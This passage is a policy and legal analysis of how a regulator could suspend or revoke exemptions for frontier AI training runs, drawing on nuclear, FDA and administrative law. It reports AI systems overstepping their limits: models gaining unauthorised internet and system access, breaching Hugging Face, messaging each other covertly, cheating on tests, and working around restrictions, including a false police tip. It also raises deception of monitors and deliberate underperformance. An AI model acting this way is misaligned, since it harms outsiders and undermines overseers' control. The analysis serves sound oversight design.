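The ground for revocation also affects whether the authority should take the weights. If the exemption is revoked because of danger, the weights are the hazard, and the authority has to control them no matter who is to blame. If the holder is at fault, taking the weights is a penalty or a way to stop the holder profiting from training it had no right to do, and the authority has to justify it as such. If policy has changed, whether to take them depends on the reason for the change. A government that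 only wants to reduce national computing use has no reason to take a checkpoint that has already been saved.

A holder has a weak claim to compensation if it was at fault, and the strongest claim if its exemption was revoked because policy changed. The claim is harder to judge if the run was dangerous but the holder did nothing wrong. The holder still chose to train a model whose abilities nobody could predict, and it would have kept the profit if the run had gone well.

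The same facts can support more than one ground, so the authority should make a separate finding on each. If a court later rejects the finding of fault, the finding of danger can still justify keeping the run stopped.

### A working list

| Ground | Trigger | Evidence | Likely false positive | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overspent compute or unapproved methods (fault) | FLOP above the budget, or a method the holder didn't declare | Chip logs and training code | Meter error, or a bug fix that looks like a new method | Hold the run while inspectors read the logs and code |
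| False statement in the application (fault) | An untrue statement that affected the grant | Documents from the time, staff testimony | An honest forecast that proved wrong | Demand an explanation; suspend if the statement concerned safety |
| Obstruction of inspectors (fault) | Refused access, or missing or altered logs | Inspectors' notes, system records | A logging failure or a real dispute over trade secrets | Set a deadline of a day, then suspend |
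| Theft of weights or weak security (danger, often fault) | A copy leaves approved storage, or defences fail a test | Access logs, an outside security test | An authorised backup, or an intrusion that never reached the weights | Isolate the storage; suspend until it is secure |
| Dangerous capability (danger) | The model fails two independent tests | The authority's own tests of a snapshot | Leaked questions or chance | Hold the run after the first failure and retest |
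| Loss of control (danger) | The model acts outside its permitted systems, resists a stop order or deceives its monitors | Full transcripts and action logs | A misconfigured test, or a person acting through the model | Stop at once and cut outside connections |
| New knowledge or policy (no fault) | A finding or law under which the authority would refuse the same run today | A published, reasoned finding | A result that later fails to replicate | Add conditions or tests; stop only if the danger is near |

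Revocation rules need a tolerance for small excesses over the compute budget. If the meters are accurate to 1% and the budget is 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP, an apparent excess of up to 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 1.6 days of training, could be measurement error. The tolerance should not cover deliberate concealment, even of a small amount, because concealment casts doubt on every other figure the holder has supplied.

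Obstruction deserves a harsher response than its direct effects suggest, because every other ground for revocation depends on logs, snapshots and transcripts that the holder controls. If the penalty for obstruction is only a fine, a holder with something to hide will pay it rather than lose the run. The authority should therefore be allowed to assume that missing evidence was unfavourable to the holder.

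Ending a run doesn't recover a stolen snapshot of the model, so theft justifies revocation mainly when the holder's security is still too weak to protect later snapshots, which will be more capable. If an attacker with a state's resources defeats good defences and the holder repairs them, a suspension is enough.

Loss of control is the ground for revocation that is easiest to confuse with a mistake by the exemption holder. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. The incidents harmed outsiders, but the people who set up the tests were mainly at fault, and a better test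 environment would fix much of the problem.

The same assessment gives an idea of the evidence an inspector would need. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth dated from January, but Anthropic found it only in August, in transcripts the first search had missed. It then screened roughly 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the screening flagged. An exemption that let the holder delete transcripts after a month would make such a search impossible.

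### What nuclear law and the AI proposals cover

Section 186 of the US Atomic Energy Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, is a useful model because it combines fault and danger in one sentence. The nuclear regulator may revoke a licence for:

- a material false statement in the application or in a required statement of fact;
- conditions, however discovered, that would have justified refusing the original application;
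- failure to build or operate the facility as the licence requires;
- a violation of the Act or of the regulator's rules.

Only the second ground requires no wrongdoing. A reactor's owner can do everything right and still lose the licence if an inspection reveals, for instance, a fault line under the site. Section 187 allows for changes of policy by making the terms of every licence subject to later laws and rules. The regulator can also suspend or modify a licence instead of revoking it, and can take any of these steps "in whole or in part", under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Modification and revocation of licenses* (2010).

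The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, keeps fault and danger further apart. It defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of the model;
- the model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

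A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that it happened. The incident alone doesn't allow anyone to stop the run. To do that, the Secretary of Commerce must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", and may then suspend development as well as use. A developer that knowingly makes false statements in its public safety reports faces fines of up to a million dollars a day. That is about a fifth of the example run's daily rent, so a developer in a hurry might decide to pay the fines.

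"Imminent" sets a lower bar than the word suggests. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in property damage, in certain ways, such as by helping with weapons or escaping control. An imminent risk is one that is "present or impending", so the risk has to exist now, but the disaster can be years away. The definition of a frontier model is too narrow for a run in progress. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so, read literally, it would not cover the example run's model until day 30.

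The bill would also license organisations to check developers' safety work. The government must revoke such a licence if technical progress makes the organisation's methods obsolete, even if the organisation followed its approved plan. The same reasoning could apply to a training exemption that rests on a test researchers later show to be unreliable.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) also bases its proposed powers on danger, and suggests that capability thresholds may eventually have to supplement its 10^25 FLOP threshold. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the proposals, lists four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk does not include automated AI research. It belongs on an exemption's list of dangerous capabilities, because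 a model that speeds up AI research can help its developer find more efficient methods that make a compute limit ineffective.

Anthropic proposes giving governments the power to block or deter deployment, with fines that rise for repeated violations, but not the power to end training. Under a pause, a power that starts at deployment would come too late, because the training run would already be over.

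### Precise triggers and broad discretion

Precise triggers let a developer, and the lenders behind a 700-million-dollar run, plan for them. They also limit political abuse, such as a government ending a rival's run merely by calling it unsafe. Honest officials have less reason to delay when they only have to read a meter or a test result. If they have to judge that a model is "unacceptable", they take personal responsibility for stopping a national champion, and may put the decision off for a week.

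Discretion is valuable because nobody can list every danger beforehand. OpenAI's trouble in 2026 began with AI agents using a software store as a message board, and few drafters in 2025 would have written a rule against that. A developer can also train a model to score just below a published threshold. The MIRI draft's power to pause a run over "worrying" capabilities avoids both problems, but it gives the developer almost no idea what would count.

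A middle course is to let officials use judgment about a fixed list of risks. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill from an earlier Congress, would have let an official prohibit deployment of a model with "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The official would have had to explain the decision, and the developer could have asked for another review or appealed. A fixed list can become outdated quickly. This one omitted loss of control, which two years later is central to serious proposals.

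Precise triggers should halt training automatically, and officials should use judgment to decide whether it resumes, because a wrongful halt costs the holder some days' rent, while a wrongful revocation can end the whole run. For dangers that nobody foresaw, section 186 offers a sensible reserve ground, which is whether the authority would have refused the original application if it had known the new facts. That ground is broad, but it ties officials to the standard they apply to every applicant. If that standard is vague, the ground for revocation will be vague too.

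### A compliant developer with a stronger model than expected

Suppose the developer of the example run has kept every condition. The authority rates dangerous abilities on a scale where 100 is the level at which it would have refused the exemption, and each doubling of training compute adds about 6 points. The developer honestly forecast a final score of 90. At the sixth test, after 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the model should score about 86, but it scores 97. The projected score at the end of the run is

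97 + 6 × log₂(5/3) ≈ 101.

That much training has cost the developer about 420 million dollars in rent, not counting idle days during tests. The developer can fairly object that it told the truth, that everyone knew forecasts were uncertain, and that the model is still below the line. It can also argue, less selfishly, that if a strong test result can end a run, the next developer will have a reason to test its model badly or to train it to underperform.

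The case for intervening is that the model could do the same harm if it were stolen or escaped control, even though the developer is not at fault. The authority permitted a model that would finish at 90 and would have refused one that finished at 101. This closely matches the second ground in section 186, except that the authority is relying on a projection, and the model it can test today is one it would have allowed.

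That exception is a reason to revoke only part of the exemption. If the scores can be wrong by two points either way, the authority should stop training at a score of 98, which the model would reach eleven days later, at about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP. It could cut the compute budget to that amount and test the model once more at the end. The developer would keep about two-thirds of its planned training. If the sixth test had already given a score of 99, the authority should stop the run at once.

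Exceeding a forecast should not by itself be a ground for revocation. If a model was forecast to reach 60 and is heading for 70, the developer's forecasting is poor and the authority should test the model more often, but the overshoot alone doesn't make the model dangerous. Developers might respond by forecasting high to leave themselves room, but a high forecast makes the exemption harder to get.

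The FRONTIER Act's emergency power does not consider a model's benefits. This is the better rule during a run, because the authority can keep the snapshot and allow training to resume if the benefits later prove to justify it. The Act would otherwise have verifiers ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under that test, the developer could also argue that a stronger model is worth more, though the extra capability would add to the risk as well. Speed matters too, because the Act gives verifiers seven days to report that new capabilities have invalidated an earlier finding. In that time the example run would do 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, almost half the interval between tests.

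Besides running its own tests, the authority can reduce the developer's incentive to hide good results. If the developer promptly reports a surprise, the authority can treat the developer as blameless for it in every later decision, including the decision on compensation.

### The July 2026 breach

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to train several research models that it didn't plan to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) began leaving messages for each other on 12 May, and an agent reached the internet on 26 May. OpenAI had not enabled either activity for many of these tasks. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who led the security response in July did not know how much it mattered.

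The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed testing the models' hacking ability, with fewer safeguards than its products have. Agents regained internet access on 8 July and began breaking into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. A security alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to investigate. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) explained that the models had been looking for the solutions to a test.

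If OpenAI had held an exemption, the loss-of-control ground would have applied from 26 May, when an agent in a training run first reached the internet without permission. The dangerous-capability ground would have applied by 11 July at the latest, since the models had by then found and used previously unknown flaws in a real company's systems. The weak-security ground would have applied on 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, although the company does not report any theft of weights. OpenAI's main fault was slow escalation. The alert came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access, long enough for the example run to complete 37% of its training.

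The FRONTIER Act's definition would fit less well. The harm that OpenAI describes, mainly stolen credentials and some private data, is far below the bill's thresholds for catastrophe. "Loss of control" fits, but the bill doesn't define it. It would also be unclear when the 72-hour deadline began, because it starts when the developer learns the facts, and one team at OpenAI knew some of them weeks before its leaders did. Under an exemption, the deadline should start when any employee or contractor knows the facts.

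In May, the right first response would have been to halt that training run and read the transcripts. By late July, revoking the exemption for the model behind the breach would have been justified. OpenAI could have argued that the fault lay in the test conditions, since it later found that the safeguards in its ordinary products could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But it also found that unauthorised communication between agents had increased over the course of a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had reinforced some of the cheating, so more training of the same kind would probably have made the model worse.

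For OpenAI's other models, a suspension would have been enough. The company responded similarly, quarantining the weights of the model mainly responsible and pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An exemption could copy that rule, and half an hour of idle chips would cost the example run about $100,000.

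The early warnings came from training, but the breach, which was the most serious part, happened during testing. An exemption that regulated only the training computation would not have covered it, so an exemption's conditions should apply to every use of the model until the run is over.

### The actions Anthropic reported in October

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reports that Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the incidents in its September assessment.

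On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October, 81 days later.

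These actions would have counted as minor cases under the loss-of-control ground, because Claude acted on outside systems in ways its operators had not intended. None of them shows a dangerous capability on the scale of the July breach, and none would have justified revocation. If any unauthorised action ended an exemption, a spam message would have ended one, and developers would soon stop looking for such cases. A better first response would be to order a full report, cut the model's access to live websites and require the holder to notify affected outsiders within days.

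Still, the authority shouldn't judge these events only by the damage they cause. OpenAI's warning signs in May did little harm either. Anthropic attributes most of its cases to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes of its breach. A more capable model with the same tendency could do far more damage. Anthropic is changing its training to make the behaviour less likely, and an exemption holder in that position should have to show at the next test that the change worked. If the behaviour is as common as before, or the model has become better at it, the authority has a much stronger case for suspending the run than it had after the first report.

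## Notice, suspension and hearing before revocation

Before revoking a licence, an agency normally tells the holder what is wrong and allows some weeks for an answer. The holder of a training exemption could keep training during those weeks. In a 30-day notice period, the example run would use about 10^26 FLOP, which is a fifth of its planned total and a hundred times the MIRI draft's threshold for banning training. If the authority instead suspended the run for those 30 days, the holder would pay about $144 million for idle chips.

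| Length of delay | Training done if the run continues | Rent wasted if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 200,000 dollars |
| 1 day | 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.8 million dollars |
| 14 days | 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 67 million dollars |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 144 million dollars |

The compliant developer's model scored 97 after 3 × 10^26 FLOP, on a scale where the authority would refuse an exemption at 100. Thirty days' notice would let the model reach about 99.5. Late in a run, notice can let the developer finish training before revocation takes effect. If an inspector found a problem on day 120 of the original 146-day schedule, training would finish four days before the notice period ended.

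A suspension also leaves chips idle, and a rough calculation shows when that loss is worth bearing. Suppose continued training might cause a billion dollars of damage, the FRONTIER Act's property-damage threshold for a catastrophe. A 30-day halt then covers its cost if it removes at least a 14% chance of that damage, and a 14-day halt does so if it removes about 7%. Nobody can estimate such chances well, but the authority can justify a short suspension on weaker evidence than a long one. This is a good reason to suspend first and hear the holder within days, roughly as regulators of other hazards do.

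### Notice and a chance to comply

Section 558(c) of the US Administrative Procedure Act, as published by govinfo, requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice of the facts and an "opportunity to demonstrate or achieve compliance" before suspending or revoking the licence. Lawyers call this notice and cure. Because it covers suspension, an American authority couldn't avoid it by calling its order temporary. The same section contains the hold-over rule for renewals.

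The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) follows the same rule for explosives licences, and its *§ 555.71 Opportunity for compliance* gives the holder 15 days to respond. In 15 days the example run would do 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than it would do between two scheduled tests.

Notice and cure suits a late report or an incomplete register of snapshots, because the holder can fix either within days and the delay doesn't make the model more dangerous. It could also work for an unapproved training method, if the holder went back to the last snapshot made without it. Discarding ten days of training would cost 48 million dollars, which is a fair penalty for breaking the rule. If a model has failed a test for dangerous abilities, the holder cannot fix the problem with paperwork.

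The Act lets an agency skip notice if the violation was wilful, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. American courts have generally read "wilful" to include careless disregard of a known duty as well as deliberate breach. The safety exception would cover most of the danger grounds for revocation, but a holder could still argue in court over whether a particular test result was urgent enough. A pause statute could prevent many of these disputes by listing the grounds that always permit immediate suspension. Officials should also have to state which exception they are using, as ATF requires of its own officials.

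### Immediate orders from the nuclear regulator

eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders* sets out the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) procedure. A licence holder can ordinarily contest an order before it takes effect. The NRC can make the order effective immediately if safety requires it or the violation was wilful, but it must give reasons.

The holder then has 20 days to answer under oath and demand a hearing. It can separately challenge the order's immediate effect by arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". NRC staff must respond within five days, and the presiding officer must uphold the order if "adequate evidence" supports it. Adequate evidence is much less than proof and roughly comparable to the grounds police need for an arrest.

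Amendments the NRC published in the Federal Register (2015) clarified that the holder must start the challenge and produce some evidence, but the staff must ultimately persuade the officer. This split would suit a training run, since the developer has the logs and the engineers who can explain them. For it to work, the developer would need to receive the authority's test results before it had to respond.

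The procedure is hard on the holder in other ways. The officer can't lift the order while considering the challenge, and a ruling in the holder's favour has no effect until the commissioners act on it. The rule requires a quick ruling but sets no deadline. When the NRC proposed an accelerated hearing after the order, it argued that this properly balanced private and governmental interests. In the example run, a holder that took all 20 days to answer and then waited five days for the staff's response would have lost 120 million dollars before any ruling.

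### How much procedure the law requires

American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, to decide whether a hearing can be held after the government has acted. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after an exchange of letters, without an oral hearing. The Court weighed his interest in the benefits, the risk of a mistake and how much that risk would fall with more procedure, and the government's interest, including the cost of extra hearings. It held that a hearing after the benefits stopped was enough.

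The constitutional guarantee behind the test protects an exemption only if the holder has a legal entitlement to keep it. A statute that lets the authority withdraw exemptions at will might not create one, but a statute that lists the grounds for revocation probably would.

A developer has a lot of money at stake, but its need is less urgent than that of a person who depends on a monthly payment. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials cut off welfare because the recipient might have nothing to live on while waiting. A developer that can rent 100,000 chips can usually survive two idle weeks, although a small company that borrowed to rent them might not.

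The risk of a mistake is easier to quantify. Suppose that one in 20 models at this stage is dangerous, and that a test fails 80% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. The probability that a model which fails once is dangerous is

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 46%.

More than half of the suspensions after a first failure would therefore stop a harmless run. If the model also fails a second, independent test, the probability that it is dangerous rises to 93%. On these numbers, the Mathews test supports suspension after the first failure, because a model with a nearly even chance of being dangerous would otherwise keep training until the second test. It supports revocation only after the second failure, because a week of retesting could prevent many mistaken revocations.

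A hearing held after a suspension also has to be prompt. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after his horse tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court accepted suspension before a hearing but faulted a law under which a trainer could serve the whole suspension before getting one. A developer that got its hearing only after its chip lease had ended would have a similar complaint.

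EU law presumes the opposite. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to be heard before an EU body takes an individual measure against them, as well as the right to see their file and receive reasons. National authorities applying EU law must respect the right to be heard as a general principle. But the Court of Justice allows exceptions when advance warning would defeat the measure. In a 2011 case about the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, it held that the EU could freeze an organisation's funds without warning, but had to disclose its evidence and hear the organisation before deciding to keep them frozen. By the same reasoning, an authority could suspend a training run without warning and hear the developer before extending the suspension.

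EU law also requires proportionality. A measure must be suitable for its aim, go no further than necessary and not impose a burden out of proportion to the benefit. If a model reached the internet through a badly configured network, disconnecting the cluster may be enough. If the trouble began in reinforcement learning, the authority could stop that stage and allow other training. The authority often won't know the cause in the first hour, so it can reasonably stop everything, then narrow the order once it has read the transcripts.

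### Clinical holds as a model

Drug trials are the closest working example of an authority stopping an experiment midway. Under eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, a drug that a company has permission to test on people is exempt from the usual requirement for approval before marketing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can issue a clinical hold to delay a planned trial or suspend one in progress.

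FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists grounds for a hold, including an unreasonable and significant risk to participants, unqualified investigators and misleading information about the drug. FDA can also impose a hold because it lacks the information to assess the risk. An AI authority would need that ground too, since a developer could otherwise keep training just because nobody had tested its model properly. FDA may also put a later trial on hold if its design plainly can't achieve its purpose, such as when it is too small to show whether the drug works.

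Unless patients face immediate and serious risk, FDA tries to settle the problem with the company before putting a trial on hold. In an emergency, FDA can order the hold by telephone. It must send written reasons within 30 days. The company then answers every point, and FDA has another 30 days to review the complete answer. The trial can't restart until FDA notifies the company that it may. In the example training run, the discussion before a hold could take place during a scheduled test, when the chips already sit idle for two days.

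The FDA can also order a partial hold. In February 2026 it stopped new patients from joining MacroGenics' trial of the cancer drug lorigerlimab but let those already taking it continue, the patient magazine CURE (2026) reported. An AI authority could likewise freeze the weights but let researchers study the latest snapshot under supervision, which would help both sides find out what went wrong. The chips might do other lawful work in the meantime.

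FDA can put a trial on hold over an investigator's misconduct before it has finished its disciplinary case. Its guidance on such cases explains that other enforcement may be too slow to protect people in a continuing trial. Ending permission is a separate step called termination, after which the company must end all its trials of the drug and recall or dispose of unused supplies (eCFR, *§ 312.44 Termination*).

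### How often FDA imposes holds and how long they last

Most FDA holds on drug testing seem to come early. In fiscal 2013 the agency's drug centre received 1,410 new applications to test drugs and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within 30 days. More than half of the held applications became active within a year. Among 956 cancer products whose applications arrived from 2014 to 2017, 75 went on hold, two-thirds of them before the first human study began. The other 25 or so, under 3% of all the products, went on hold after testing had started, which is the situation closest to a suspended training run.

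The annual number of clinical holds at FDA's drug centre nearly doubled from 198 in 2012 to 380 in fiscal 2022, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline While Those For Drugs Hit* (2023). Of the 380, 121 were partial. The total is hard to interpret without the number of trials. For biological products, which a different FDA centre reviews, the share of applications on hold fell from 26% in fiscal 2021 to 8.4% by the third quarter of fiscal 2024, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. An FDA official credited earlier talks with companies and better staff training, among other changes. The official had an interest in that explanation, but it is plausible because members of Congress had complained that FDA was imposing holds over problems a conversation could have solved.

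Clinical holds last much longer than a developer could tolerate during a training run. Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development*, examined 39 publicly disclosed holds on cancer drugs from 2016 to 2021. The median hold lasted 74 days for toxicity and 108 days for manufacturing problems. At the example run's rent, those delays would cost $355 million and $518 million. The median change in market value accompanying a toxicity hold was a 15% fall for small and medium-sized companies and zero for large ones.

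Holds on gene and cell therapies lasted even longer. Of 33 holds that companies announced from 2020 to 2022, FDA had lifted about 80% by the end of the study period, after an average of 6.2 months. Companies may not announce every hold, so these samples probably miss some, and part of each delay is time the company spends collecting data or redesigning the trial.

A long suspension can end an experiment without anyone deciding to end it. *Analysis of Suspension of Clinical Trials for Drug Registration in China* covers 294 suspended trials, of which only 26 had restarted and 80 had ended early. Of the 147 suspended for more than a year, three restarted. Many had stopped because the drug didn't work or the money ran out, so the low figure doesn't show that suspension itself ended them. Marc Scheineson, a former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that some American trials also go through several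 rounds of questions and never come off hold.

Companies rarely fight a hold in court. Regenxbio, a gene therapy company, sued in November 2019, arguing that FDA had imposed a hold without warning or a reasoned explanation. FDA removed the hold in January 2020. An AI authority could copy FDA's grounds for holds, its partial holds and its practice of talking to the company first, but it would need much shorter deadlines.

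### A 14-day procedure for the example run

Because the authority already has the run's records, it can work in days. Suppose the model fails its sixth test.

| Time after the order | Step | Rent paid while idle |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | An inspector orders the run to stop and names the ground | 0 |
| Hour 6 | A senior official outside the inspection team confirms, narrows or cancels the order | 1.2 million dollars |
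| Hour 24 | The holder receives written reasons and the evidence | 4.8 million dollars |
| Day 4 | The holder replies under oath | 19 million dollars |
| Day 6 | An independent panel hears both sides and rules on whether adequate evidence supports the suspension | 29 million dollars |
| Day 9 | Outside evaluators finish a second test of the latest snapshot | 43 million dollars |
| Day 10 | The authority sends the holder the results and its proposed decision | 48 million dollars |
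| Day 12 | The holder replies | 58 million dollars |
| Day 13 | The panel holds a final hearing | 62 million dollars |
| Day 14 | The authority decides, or the suspension ends | 67 million dollars |

The senior official can catch obvious mistakes, such as an order for the wrong cluster, before they cost more than about a million dollars. At its first hearing, the panel decides only whether there is enough evidence to keep the chips idle and whether a smaller restriction would do. If it finds too little evidence, training resumes that day, without the further approval that the NRC's rule would require.

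The evaluators who run the second test shouldn't have worked on the first, and should use different questions. After a suspected loss of control, outside engineers would instead read the transcripts and try to reproduce the behaviour, and after a suspected theft of weights, they would examine the access logs. Some investigations will take longer than nine days, particularly if the holder's records are poor.

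A developer may also need more than three days to answer a complicated charge. It should be able to ask for extra time, but the suspension should continue through the added days. Otherwise, the developer could keep asking for delays until the suspension ended.

The panel has to be available at short notice. With a 5% false-alarm rate and ten tests per run, 20 exempt runs would produce about ten false alarms over roughly five months, or one every two weeks. Real dangers and other kinds of breach would add more cases. One full-time panel would therefore be busy almost constantly, and the authority would need a second for overlapping cases.

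### Evidence that the holder can't see in full

The developer needs to see the evidence to answer it, but some of it loses its value once disclosed. If the authority hands over its test questions, the developer can train the next snapshot on them. The developer could instead receive the scores, the model's full answers to a sample of questions that the authority then retires, and the procedure the evaluators followed. An expert both sides accept could check the remaining questions for any that were leaked, ambiguous or wrongly graded.

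Intelligence is harder to share because disclosure could expose a source, such as someone inside a foreign government who reported that hackers had reached the developer's storage. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a US appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company, which President Obama had ordered to sell wind farms near a naval site, was entitled to see and rebut the unclassified evidence but not to see the classified evidence. That right would be of little help to a developer if all the important evidence were classified.

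The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2013 judgment on sanctions against Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. It held that EU judges can examine secret material themselves and decide whether the reasons for secrecy are sound. If the reasons are not sound and the authority still refuses to disclose the material, the judges must disregard it. Britain uses special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who argue for the excluded party in closed sessions. Such an advocate generally can't take instructions from the client after seeing the secret evidence, so a developer with an innocent explanation may never learn that it needs to give one. The panel should therefore require that the developer receive at least a summary specific enough to answer, including details such as the date and the storage system involved, before it lets secret evidence support revocation.

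The MIRI draft from Scher and colleagues allows disclosure of a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary and with protective measures. The panel could protect that identity by questioning the whistleblower in private and giving the developer the substance of the account. A detailed and plausible allegation from an employee can justify a short suspension by itself, but revocation should rest on logs or tests that confirm it.

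The developer also has secrets to protect, because an inspector who reads its training code could learn methods worth more than the idle rent. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors can't remove data or storage devices from a training site, and the Technical Body logs access to training data. But the draft also requires the Technical Body to pass everything it learns to the United States and China without filtering, so an American developer contesting a suspension would be explaining its methods to the government of its main foreign rivals. Under the draft, inspectors on special challenge visits must already limit what they pass on to what is relevant to the agreement, and negotiators could extend that limit to hearings. Domestic courts often let a competitor's lawyers, but not its engineers, see trade secrets, and the panel could do the same.

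### Suspension as a weapon against rivals

A suspension costs the holder millions in idle chips at no expense to competitors, so a competitor could try to trigger one by sending the authority a string of alarming reports. Officials can't ignore such reports, because competitors have the expertise to notice real problems. But officials can require the sender to disclose its interest and swear to the facts, and unless the danger looks immediate, they can check the holder's logs before ordering a suspension. Nobody who recently worked for a competitor or holds shares in one should sit on the hearing panel.

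Governments may also misuse the power. As with renewals, if either country can use it alone, one may use it to obstruct the other, but if both must agree, the developer's home government can protect a dangerous run. One compromise is to let either country order a 72-hour halt, which would continue after that only if the Technical Body confirmed it.

The number of such orders would need a limit. The MIRI draft caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country, but 20 unconfirmed halts of 72 hours would idle the example run for 60 days, at a cost of 288 million dollars. A limit of two per run would keep that cost to at most 29 million dollars. The cap should count only orders that the Technical Body refuses to confirm, so a government that correctly identifies problems doesn't lose the power to report another.

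The authority could also publish how often it suspends each holder, on what grounds and with what result. Outsiders could then see whether it treats one company more harshly than others, though with only a few exempt runs they might find it hard to tell bias from bad luck or worse safety practices.

### The decision, and what happens without one

By day 14 the evidence must meet a higher standard. American agencies usually need to show that their case is more likely right than wrong, and the same standard would suit revocation. Under the earlier assumptions, one failed test puts the probability of danger at 46%, slightly below that standard, while two failures put it well above. If the model fails once and then passes, the probability is still about 15%, three times the starting figure. In that case the authority should let training resume but test again early, perhaps after another 10^25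 FLOP, which takes three days.

A suspension should end automatically if the authority hasn't decided whether to revoke the exemption by a fixed deadline. The default for renewals is the opposite: an undecided application stops the run. The defaults differ because a renewal applicant wants more than the authority originally granted, while a suspended holder is still within its term and budget. Without a deadline, the authority could effectively revoke an exemption by never completing its case, as the MIRI draft's open-ended pause orders would allow.

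American mining law offers a precedent. Under the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, an inspector can close a mine at once if it poses an imminent danger to the public. The order expires after 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing at or near the site. The Supreme Court upheld the power to close a mine before a hearing in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981).

If the suspension ended automatically, training of a dangerous model could resume because an evaluator was slow. The panel should be able to extend the suspension once, for seven days, if adequate evidence still supports it and the authority identifies the work that remains. The longest possible suspension would then be 21 days and cost about 101 million dollars. The authority could issue a second order only on new facts. By day 21, it must revoke the exemption on the evidence it has, reduce the compute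 budget, or let the run continue under closer testing.

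## Stopping the run and securing what it has produced

The example run would break down dozens of times a day, so its software has to restart the training job automatically. Whoever carries out a stop order must switch off the automatic restart before ending the job, or the job may be running again minutes later.

### The first 24 hours

The authority should send the order to the holder, the data centre's owner and every other site in the run at the same time. All of them should immediately stop all deletions and outbound transfers. Training software commonly keeps only the last few snapshots, and many logging systems overwrite old entries, so evidence can disappear without anyone meaning to destroy it. Stopping transfers is urgent because weights can be copied out quickly. If the example run trains a model with 2 trillion weights at two bytes each, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can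 transfer the 4-terabyte copy in under an hour.

The inspector then decides whether the holder may save a final snapshot. If snapshots are hourly, waiting for the next one allows at most 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP of further training, or 0.03% of the run. For the compliant developer whose model scored 97, that hour would add about 0.004 points. Waiting would preserve at most $200,000 of the developer's work, so the better reason to wait is to preserve evidence, since the final snapshot is the closest to whatever prompted the order. Most training software can save on command, which cuts the wait to minutes.

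Even a few minutes are too long if the danger comes from what the model or an intruder is doing now. A model acting on outside systems for an hour can do more harm than an extra hour of training would. If a thief is copying files from storage, a new snapshot gives the thief a better model to steal. In both cases the inspector should cut the cluster's outside connections and stop the job without saving. Leaving the chips powered for a short time preserves unfinished transcripts in their memory, but if anyone doubts that the cluster is isolated, the inspector should cut the power too. The previous snapshot survives whether or not the power stays on.

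The halt has to include copies of the model that are running but not being trained, such as those that generate attempts for reinforcement learning or answer questions from the holder's staff.

Once everything has stopped, administrators lock every account that can start jobs, read snapshots or alter logs. A few named engineers keep access, with an inspector beside them. Locking accounts earlier can prevent the engineers from stopping the job cleanly. Accounts used by software need locking too, because AI agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster in July 2026.

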